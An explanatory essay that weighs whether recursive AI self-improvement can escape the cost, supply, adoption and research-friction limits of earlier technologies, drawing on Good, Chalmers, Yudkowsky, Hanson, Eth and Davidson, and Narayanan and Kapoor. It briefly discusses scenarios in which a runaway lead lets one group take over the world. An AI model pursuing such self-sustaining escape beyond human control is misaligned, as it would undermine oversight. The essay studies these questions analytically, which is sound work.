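# Whether Self-Improving AI Can Escape the Economic and Organisational Limits That Held Back Earlier Technologies

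## What a feedback loop in AI research is and what can limit it

A technology has a feedback loop when its products help to improve it. Engineers design new computer chips on computers, and toolmakers cut the parts of better lathes on older lathes. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has such a loop, because the companies that build the most capable AI systems use them to write code, run experiments and check results for the next ones. Some researchers expect this loop to speed up AI progress so much that the ordinary limits on a new technology, such as its cost or people's slowness to adopt it, will stop mattering much. Others expect AI to run into the same limits as other technologies.

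Three earlier technologies serve as comparisons because their advocates expected growth that did not come. Nuclear power uses the heat of splitting atoms to make electricity, and many of its backers hoped that experience with each reactor would make the next one cheaper. Nanotechnology, in its most ambitious form, meant machines that would assemble products, including copies of themselves, atom by atom. Expert systems were programs that applied rules engineers wrote down after interviewing specialists. Companies bought them eagerly in the 1980s, but interest later fell away.

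### How an AI model gets better

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, a computer adjusts those numbers, example by example, until the model's output comes close to what its developers want. This takes data and an enormous amount of calculation, called compute. Developers can improve a model by adding more of either or by finding better methods. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which means that reaching a given level of capability takes less training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

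Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if its training data contained fewer near-duplicate web pages. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) follows a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides this sort of work into six phases:

1. Decide: the researcher judges that the idea deserves time and compute ahead of its rivals.
2. Design: the researcher plans a fair test, say two small models that differ only in whether someone filtered their data.
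3. Build: someone writes the filter and the code for the test.
4. Run: the team trains both small models and watches for crashes.
5. Analyse: the team compares the scores and asks whether the gain would survive in a much larger model.
6. Communicate: the researcher writes up the result and persuades colleagues to use the filter in the core training run, the one that produces the next model.

Most of the compute goes into tests of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

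AI systems help most with the tasks in the middle of the list. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. AI systems also help with running experiments, but unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures for its agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that serves a finished model to its users. In analysis, AI systems already draw charts and find patterns across many runs, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

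People still make most of the decisions. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. There are signs that this is changing, though. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and gave various models the work up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, beat the human 64 percent of the time. In a separate set of moments where the human had already chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time, so the main test measures recovery from wrong turns more than good judgement.

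If the duplicate filter works, the next model is a little more capable for the same compute. In the next round of ideas, that model writes a little more of the code and catches a few more of the crashes, and so helps to find better methods.

### Good's inference and its missing step

The idea that such a loop might run away dates back at least to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention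 that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one by the end of the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer, quotes both remarks in *Technological Singularity*.

The first half of this argument is hard to fault, since a machine that is better than people at every intellectual task is by definition better at designing machines. But "unquestionably" is too strong. The next machine will be better, but it may be only slightly better, and the gain after that may be smaller still.

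The philosopher David Chalmers takes the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, and in *The Singularity* (2010) he identifies the argument's missing premise. He calls it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also explains how the thesis might fail. A 10 percent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If that pattern continued forever, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting level, whereas steady growth of 10 percent per generation would double it within eight generations and continue from there. The thesis might also fail because intelligence has a ceiling, or because a more intelligent system need not be a better designer.

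Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the same question with the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Enrico Fermi's team slowly withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod from a pile of uranium and graphite. After each pull but the last, the neutron level rose and then flattened out. Neutrons were already producing new neutrons, but each led on average to fewer than one. After the last pull, the average was 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Yudkowsky does not claim that AI must behave like uranium, and he notes that Fermi understood the atoms well enough to calculate the turning point in advance, while nobody understands intelligence that well.

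### Four terms that writers run together

*Feedback loop* is the weakest of the terms. Cunningham and colleagues point out that most technologies arguably have feedback loops and that AI has had them for a long time, so we can infer very little about the speed of progress from the existence of one.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems improving the AI systems that succeed them, but writers disagree about what counts. A note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists several usages. Some people apply the term to any feedback from models to better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that runs without people. Anthropic uses it only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Recursive self-improvement in the loosest sense has been happening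 for some time, but as of June 2026 it had not begun in Anthropic's sense. Cunningham and colleagues abandoned the phrase as a technical term.

They instead use the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for AI progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. Doubling at a steady rate does not count as acceleration. The reaction in the Chicago pile doubled every two minutes, so it would have qualified only if that doubling time had been shrinking. Rapid progress also doesn't show that a process is self-sustaining if people keep adding inputs, as they do in AI. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Even full automation would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because each improvement could still be harder to achieve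 than the last.

In formal models, an *intelligence explosion* means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chalmers quotes an early essay by Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, then three, and so on. Because each interval is half the last, infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. As Chalmers says, physics rules out the infinity, though it may allow the process to run a very long way first. Outside formal models, the term generally means a very fast, compounding rise in capabilities.

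### What can slow a loop down

One limit can come from research itself, which often has *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Someone proofreading a long document, for example, catches most of the errors on the first reading, a few on the second, and perhaps only one on the third. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has taken more and more research.

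A *bottleneck* is the one input whose scarcity holds back the whole process. Suppose a dinner needs 20 minutes of chopping and then 60 minutes in the oven. Extra cooks could cut the chopping to two minutes, but the total time would only fall from 80 minutes to 62. The parts that have not sped up limit the overall pace, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began to produce more code than people could comfortably check, and human review became a new bottleneck.

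*Elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If a gardener gets about 0.3 percent more tomatoes from one percent more fertiliser, with the same plot and watering, the elasticity of tomatoes to fertiliser is about 0.3. If the gardener keeps adding fertiliser without adding more water, the elasticity will fall, because water has become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a research loop by multiplying the elasticities of its links, so a low elasticity at any link weakens the whole loop.

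Other trouble comes from outside. A *constraint*, in this sense, is anything outside the loop that limits how fast a technology improves or spreads. Six kinds matter for the comparison between AI and earlier technologies:

- Unit cost is what it takes to produce one more unit, whether a kilowatt-hour or an hour of an AI agent's work. Udinmwen reported in November that top researchers were running up coding-agent bills of $23,000 a day.
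- Capital is the money that investors must commit before the returns arrive. AI companies still pay for most of their spending with outside investment, according to Cunningham and colleagues.
- Complementary inputs are the things a technology needs alongside it, which for AI include chips, electricity and data.
- Skills and organisation cover the people who know how to use the technology and the routines they work by. Anthropic's staff, with AI help, now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue.
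- Diffusion is the spread of a working technology into everyday use. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten saw no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.
- Law and public consent include permits, safety rules and the willingness of neighbours and voters to put up with the thing at all.

Good's argument does not address any of these. When Chalmers restates it, he adds the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others, such as a disaster or a deliberate ban. Chalmers admits that limited resources are hard to classify, because a shortage of chips might stop a machine from using its ability to design a successor, or it might mean that the machine never had the ability. So someone can accept the proportionality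 thesis and still think that money, electricity or the law will determine the pace of progress.

### Three meanings of "escape"

People who say that AI will escape these limits may have any of three claims in mind.

One is *research escape*, the self-sustaining acceleration described earlier, in which AI research keeps speeding up without more researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

*Financial escape* happens when a technology earns enough to buy more of what it needs. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the compute to train still better models. This loop can run without anyone finding a better method. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly already happening at individual companies, whose growth lets them afford more chips and data. However, money only relieves shortages of things that are for sale, and a company that can pay for a power line may still wait years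 for it.

*Adoption escape* happens when the technology affects the world without depending on slow adopters. For example, an AI company might sell finished software itself instead of persuading other firms to reorganise around its models.

A technology can escape in one of these ways and not in another. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, where answers are often easy to check, but improves much more slowly at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Research would then escape with little effect on ordinary life. Adoption could also continue with no acceleration in research. Anthropic expects that even if model capabilities froze at their June 2026 level, firms would go on finding uses for them for some time.

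Sometimes AI can speed up one part of a task but not another. Within weeks of starting work on Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find security flaws in important software, Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand serious ones. Repairs, unlike the search, had to wait for slow adopters, so patching became the bottleneck. Anthropic expects similar delays in much other work, even if AI research becomes fully automated. For example, however intelligent an AI is, it cannot observe a drug's effects over decades of use until those decades have passed.

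## The case that AI research can escape the earlier limits

Several writers have argued that AI research can outrun the limits on earlier technologies, and each stresses a different part of the case. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Skilled research labour is the scarce input in most technologies, and AI is the first technology that produces it.
2. Once a company has trained an AI researcher, it can copy the system and run it faster at once, without building a new factory.
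3. An AI company is its own first customer, so the loop does not have to wait for anyone else to adopt the product.
4. Better algorithms make existing chips worth more, so a fixed stock of chips does not fix the pace of progress.
5. Investors pay for the next round of chips and training before the revenue arrives.

These points mainly support the claim that AI research can escape the earlier limits. The investors give some reason to think it can escape the financial limits too, but nothing in the list implies that the rest of the economy will change quickly.

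### A technology that supplies researchers

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that the supply of skilled researchers has limited how fast technology advances, with human research effort growing about 4 percent a year. The paper estimates that the amount of work AI systems could do was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year companies had 2.5 times as much compute for running models and each unit of compute could do about ten times as much work. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort would grow at closer to the AI rate. But the 25-fold figure measures how many copies of a given model companies could run, and extra copies of a model that cannot do research add nothing to research. The argument therefore depends on AI being able to do all, or very nearly all, of a researcher's job.

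Earlier tools did only part of the work of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that most technologies multiply researchers' productivity once at best. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) disagree about the case of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools partly to build better tools. The economist Robin Hanson asked why, if such loops can produce runaway progress, Engelbart's team did not pull far ahead of everyone else.

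Yudkowsky replied that the tools left the hard part to people. A word processor makes cutting and pasting easy, but it does not come up with good arguments. If dealing with the typewriter takes only a tenth as much of a writer's intellectual effort as Engelbart supposed, a hoped-for gain of 20 percent falls to 2 percent. Yudkowsky compared such tools to a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. A compiler run on its own code might make itself 50 percent faster, but the faster version is no better at finding improvements, so the gain comes only once.

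In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky extends the point to all of history. Every invention from farming to the computer came from human brains of essentially the same design. People could not use the proceeds to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI system could put its gains into more hardware, higher speed and better algorithms for thinking. Yudkowsky calls the returns on this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and expects them to be large. One of his reasons is that, according to the fossil record, evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that brains did not become steeply harder to improve.

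Yudkowsky admits that this comparison is badly oversimplified, and he lists facts that point the other way. For example, if a chess program is unchanged, each equal gain in playing strength requires multiplying its computing power. The reinvestment argument is a good reason to think AI could behave differently from earlier technologies, but it doesn't show how large the returns are.

People still choose most of the problems in AI research. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark respond to the objection that this choice matters most, arguing that acceleration would compound even if Claude never learned to pick good problems. They argue that big ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's leading models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which they say Claude does well.

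By Amdahl's law, if people keep 5 percent of the work and do it no faster than before, research can speed up at most twentyfold. That would be an enormous gain, but a one-time one, like the gain from compilers. Research can keep accelerating only if AI keeps reducing the share of the work that people do.

There is some early evidence that AI research can escape the earlier limits. In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However,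 people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

### Copies, speed and short cycles

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate the effect in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. A company with enough chips to train a leading model in 2025 could then use them to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

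They add that the first AI systems able to replace human researchers might be very expensive to run. If a system needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would match only a few thousand people until better software made the system more efficient. Every copy also occupies chips that the company could use for experiments.

Yudkowsky thinks that the speed of minds matters more than their number, and that better design matters more than either. Ten people working for ten years can usually do things that a hundred people cannot do in one year. Neurons are slow and waste a lot of energy, so he sees no physical reason why thought could not run a million times faster than ours, at least when it doesn't have to wait for events in the outside world.

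Not needing a new factory matters because the speed of a loop depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it returns. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an investor can choose between multiplying money by 100 in a year and earning 0.1 percent an hour. With constant reinvestment, the hourly return multiplies the money more than 6,000-fold over the year. For the same reason, he expects a self-improving AI to work first on its own code, where changes take effect quickly, and to leave chip factories for later.

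### The laboratory as its own customer

An AI company can use a new model itself as soon as it works, whereas the inventors of a new reactor design don't benefit until a power company orders one. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview before its release, and in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

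Anthropic also runs a test that resembles a small-scale version of the loop. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training.

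None of this required anyone outside the company to reorganise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the general point in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024): "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research". Clark put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

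But a company can only speed up the work it does itself. Yudkowsky makes this point against Engelbart, whose team depended on outsiders for its chips and electricity. If a group creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own productivity speeds up progress overall by only 0.5 percent. AI companies are much better placed than Engelbart was, because they write most of the software that matters to them. They still depend on others for much of their hardware and power, so using their own products helps them mainly with software. A laboratory can also be slow to adopt its own products, as Anthropic found when human review could not keep up with Claude's code.

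### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

Eth and Davidson consider a worst case for hardware, in which the supply of chips stops growing as soon as AI can do every task in AI research, and ask whether software alone could keep progress accelerating. Software here covers the design of models, training methods, data, and the programs that let a model use tools or work in several steps. They estimate that software efficiency was already doubling about every six months while people did most of the research.

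They explain the loop with a toy model. Suppose a stock of chips can run one AI researcher, which produces one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months the same chips can run two copies. Whether the next doubling takes more or less time than the first depends on how many more papers it needs. In the table, "fizzle" means each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and "explosion" means it takes one and a half times as many.

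| Copies running | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder whether progress fizzles or explodes. In the fizzle, it gets harder faster than the workforce grows, so each doubling of efficiency takes longer. In the explosion, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the doublings come so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after eight months if nothing else intervened. The dividing line is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, which gives steady exponential growth. Eth and Davidson think AI software is probably on the explosive side, at least while hardware is also growing, but they are quite uncertain. They expect physical limits to end an explosion eventually, and see no reason why those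 limits should lie just above human ability.

AI software could improve dramatically even if each doubling took longer than the last. If the first doubling took a month and each later one took 35 percent longer, the software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to the yearly progress of leading systems in 2025, including the gains from new hardware. The improvement would also start from systems that could already do all of AI research.

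### Scarce experiments and long training runs

Eth and Davidson concede two obstacles. The first is that software improved quickly in years when compute was also growing quickly. Perhaps the extra chips did much of the work by letting researchers run more and larger experiments, in which case progress would slow once the chips stopped coming. They offer several replies:

- Better algorithms make each experiment cheaper. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale.
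- Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of the compute.
- Plentiful AI labour could get more out of each experiment by catching bugs beforehand, choosing more promising ideas and stopping a run as soon as the answer is clear.
- Some improvements need few large experiments, such as better instructions for a finished model. The field might even move to AI systems that designers specify explicitly instead of training.

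The point about experiments needing less compute is the most important, but it assumes that experiments on models of a given size stay informative. If researchers always have to test ideas close to the scale of the newest model, each test will use the same share of the chips as before, and better algorithms will not let them run more tests. Eth and Davidson themselves point out that, in the past, each increase in hardware made new kinds of algorithm workable, and researchers could pick the easiest improvements at each new scale. With fixed hardware, those easy improvements would run out. They therefore halve their best guess for the strength of the loop, which leaves a range that includes both fizzle and explosion.

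The other obstacle is training time, which can be months for a leading model. If every generation needs another long run, it hardly helps for AI systems to produce ideas faster. Eth and Davidson reply that some improvements need no retraining and that companies can choose to make training runs shorter. Suppose a run takes two months and better algorithms then make training 30 times more efficient. The company could cut the next run to about 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. If each run is somewhat shorter than the last, long training times delay an explosion but don't prevent it.

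The reply works in theory, but it requires a stronger loop to begin with, because about a third of the efficiency gain in this example, counted in doublings, goes into saving time. Eth and Davidson leave both obstacles as open questions, but still call a software explosion "at least decently likely" if society does not prevent it. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating software loop at roughly even.

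### Money in advance

Eth and Davidson can leave investors out of their model because the self-improvement loop runs on chips that a company already has. But somebody must first pay for the chips and training runs needed to produce a fully capable AI researcher.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also rely on continued spending, though less than one might expect. They ask what it would take to fit a century of technological progress into the ten years after AI matches human researchers. In their simple model, research effort must rise about 600-fold, and they raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow physical experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold without any software feedback loop. Extra compute for running models accounts for a thousandfold of that increase. Without it, better algorithms would only just meet the 10,000-fold requirement.

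Investors were willing to fund AI research in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was valued at almost $1 trillion as it prepared to go public. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the technology analyst Michael Spencer, who observed that the latest huge seed rounds, the first large sums that startups raise, went to companies working on recursive self-improvement.

This premise has the least argument behind it. A high valuation reflects what investors expect, and investors have been wrong about new technologies before. The premise is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI companies need not wait for outside adoption. Investors eventually want a return from customer revenue, so if other firms adopt AI too slowly, the money for the next round may run out.

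### Why the historical comparisons might not apply

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can settle the question by finding the right historical parallel. Hanson favours what psychologists call the outside view, predicting how something will go from how similar things went. This works well for guessing when you will finish your Christmas shopping, because last year's shopping was much the same. For AI, though, people choose different parallels and get different answers. Hanson compares it with the arrival of farming and industry, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it with the steady improvement of computer chips. One online commenter compared it with past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which came true.

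Yudkowsky would rather ask what caused growth in each case and whether AI changes that cause. Chips improved steadily while human engineers worked at a constant speed, so faster engineers should improve them faster. To cancel this effect, chips would have to become harder to improve just as AI systems took over the work, which he thinks would be a strange coincidence. Hanson worries that this reasoning relies on quantities nobody has measured, such as the difficulty of the next improvement. Yudkowsky gives a good reason not to extend old curves blindly, but without those measurements we can't use his approach to predict how fast AI will improve.

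Yudkowsky himself compares AI with nanotechnology in a 2008 post from his debate with Hanson. He argues that a mature molecular factory would take over much of its own supply chain. Atoms would serve as perfectly made spare parts, and a factory that could build solar cells could power itself. However, someone would still have to design and debug everything it made. Computers already carry out every instruction exactly, he notes, and it still takes millions of programmers to get useful results from them. He thinks AI is different because it could take over the design work as well.

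Supporters of the case would have to make their own argument that AI differs from nuclear power, because Yudkowsky uses the Chicago pile to illustrate a chain reaction, not to discuss the nuclear industry. They would have to argue that reactors produce electricity rather than nuclear engineers, so cheap power does little to improve the next design. They would also need to argue that the industry learns only as fast as it builds plants, whereas a better algorithm can run on existing chips almost at once. Both claims are plausible for software but much less convincing for the data centres and power stations that AI depends on.

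Supporters would also have to claim that modern AI differs from expert systems. A company that bought more expert systems still needed people to write and update the rules, whereas modern AI systems learn from data and can help to build their successors. Yudkowsky comes close to this point when he criticises early AI researchers for concentrating on symbols that people consciously manipulate and overlooking the mental work underneath. But the difference would shrink if AI research had to rely on the last of Eth and Davidson's ways around scarce experiments, which is AI that designers specify explicitly, because expert systems came from that tradition.

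Of the five premises, the claim that AI can be copied needs the least further evidence, since anyone with enough chips can run another copy of a model. The claim about research labour needs evidence that AI can both choose problems and work on them. A laboratory can usefully be its own customer only if its staff and routines can absorb what its models produce. Investors have to keep paying until revenue catches up with spending. The case depends most on whether better algorithms can keep research accelerating on the same chips. If they can't, the pace will depend on how quickly companies can get more chips and the electricity to run them.

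## The case that AI remains bound by the same limits

An AI company that wants more chips and electricity has to get them from somebody else. Robin Hanson argues that forecasters habitually underrate this kind of dependence. Other sceptics think the main obstacle is the slow spread of new products, the friction of research itself, or whichever step AI does worst. These arguments are independent, so refuting one may not refute the others.

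### Dreams of self-sufficiency

The title of Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) refers to economic self-sufficiency. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. People have since become rich because each place specialises and trades with others. A product may contain parts from distant factories, which get their materials from elsewhere. All this shipping costs far less than specialisation saves, and specialists who work close together are also much better at improving what they do.

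Hanson suspects that human minds, which evolved for life in tribes, haven't adjusted to how much trade matters. Futurists keep imagining small units that prosper on their own, such as a space colony or a program that improves itself until it can outthink everyone. He grants that small isolated units are becoming more capable, but small units that trade are too, and they remain far ahead. He therefore expects few people to choose isolation.

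One of Hanson's examples is a nanotechnology factory the size of a refrigerator that could turn a few chemicals into any standard consumer product. When he wrote, manufacturing accounted for about 15 percent of GDP, and the machinery for it about 5 percent. On its own, control over individual atoms could make only the machinery cheap. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, the factory would also have to handle quality control, waste and its own errors without human help, which would take AI far more advanced than anything available at the time.

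Hanson calls runaway AI progress in one place a "local singularity". A small group makes a sudden advance that helps it make further advances, until it can take over everything. He says this assumes that progress in the group's field depends only on advances in that field, which the group can keep producing at will, and that great progress in that one field is enough to let the group take over the world. Hanson wrote that no technology had yet fitted this description.

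Hanson's argument would fail if an AI company could keep accelerating without newer chips or outside research, and if its lead in AI gave it power over everything else. Eth and Davidson's software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would largely meet the first condition. Showing only that a self-sufficient AI company is possible would not refute Hanson, because he concedes that it is. He doubts that its benefits would outweigh its costs.

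The best reply came from a reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, where he reposted the essay during his debate with Yudkowsky. The reader said the real issue was companies like Google, which take from the rest of the world but don't share everything they build. Such a company keeps the benefits of trade and can still pull ahead. This describes AI companies well, since they buy specialised chips, train on other people's text and can use their best models before anyone else. But a company that relies on suppliers can't grow much faster than they do unless it learns to need less from them.

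Hanson expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass for human in conversation. That forecast now looks wrong. Companies have built general-purpose language models that can talk about almost anything, because a broadly capable program turned out to be worth the cost. But they built them with chips and data from all over the world, so his point about supply still holds.

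### From the laboratory to everyday use

Even a company that made all its own chips would need customers. This point is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the economy as electricity and other powerful technologies did, through several stages that move at different speeds.

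Narayanan illustrates the stages with software engineering in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* First, researchers improve the models. Then companies turn them into products, such as coding agents. Next, early users learn how to work with the products. Programmers found, for example, that letting an agent write code with little supervision was a poor way to make production software. Finally, organisations rearrange themselves around the technology. Firms might stop buying standard software and have AI write programs for each team. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

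His main precedent is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove machines throughout the building through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing the engine with electric power and changing nothing else, which didn't work. It took 40 years to develop factories that sent power wherever they needed it and were organised around the assembly line. The change also required new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws.

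Narayanan and Kapoor think that self-improving AI would face the same delays as earlier technologies. In their newsletter's guide to the essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that better technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside the system. American air traffic control, for instance, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm in failing to modernise. A more intelligent model would not by itself fix the institutions that have delayed the change.

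In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement, but by July 2026 Narayanan considered it achievable in the laboratory. He now stresses that the term covers a wide range. At one extreme, a model proposes many small changes to its own design, and software tests them and keeps the ones that work. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the whole worldwide research community, hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas all feed into better systems. He also says that self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence are four separate things, none of which implies any of the others.

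Some of the evidence for delay comes from his team's tests of agents. An agent that scores 70 percent may succeed every time on 70 percent of tasks, or it may fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. A business can safely hand over work only to the first kind, and standard benchmarks don't distinguish the two. The team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

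The historical part of the argument is weaker. Electrification doesn't tell us how long AI will take, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now release new AI capabilities to users almost instantly. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that a gradual start doesn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. That seems right, because an intelligence explosion could also begin slowly. Narayanan himself says that the framework holds unless some discontinuity occurs, and he names recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. The newsletter guide also says that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives. So the framework isn't evidence that self-improvement would change little.

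AI research may not have to wait for the later stages. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares Waymo's self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a game-playing program. Waymo's development goes back 20 years, and its engineers test each stage in painstaking field trials. AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, and after only three hours it played chess better than any human ever had. AI research falls between the two. A company can check within hours whether new code runs faster, but it may need customers to find out whether a model is more useful. The argument about stages is therefore strong against adoption escape but much weaker against research escape.

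### Friction inside the laboratory

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also doubts that AI research can escape these limits. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, he accepts that AI models have become central to building better models, and he expected a year or more of rapid progress. But he argues that a runaway loop requires each generation to bring larger improvements than the last, without friction building up. He thinks friction will build up, so that in hindsight progress will look more linear than exponential.

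Part of the friction arises because AI can automate only narrow work. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error rate on unseen text, but top researchers have to make many ideas work together without a gain in one area spoiling another. Lambert says that more than 90 percent of the challenge in post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main training run, lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He also recalls that AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

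Each additional agent also helps less than the last. A researcher with three or four agents working on different parts of a problem gets far more done than one with none. Some people can usefully direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Because the agents are copies of similar models, they tend to suggest similar things, so 10,000 of them are worth much less than 10,000 different researchers. People will also continue to decide which projects get the most compute, though Lambert considers this a minor source of friction.

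A study from the summer of 2026, described in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), supports part of this argument. The researchers took questions from papers that scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, but had not yet published. AI agents had to design and run their own studies to answer them, and those scientists graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed badly at the research. They made poor use of feedback and carried on with approaches that had obviously failed.

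But an agent that can't complete a study alone may still help a researcher work faster. Salvaggio also reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, so friction had evidently not stopped AI from speeding up its own development.

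Companies could also reduce the repetition by training their agents differently, and Salvaggio agrees that more variety is not impossible. They could let AI systems assign the tasks, though Lambert expects those systems to run out of good tasks soon enough too. He may be right, but he gives no measurement of how quickly the value of extra agents falls, which determines the shape of the curve.

Lambert combines these points with the older idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. The summary Lambert quotes supports this with patents per person, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is poor evidence, because patent counts don't measure what the inventions are worth, and American incomes have kept growing at about 2 percent a year since 1870.

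In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that research gets harder over time, and compares it to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. As evidence, he cites the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, which fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

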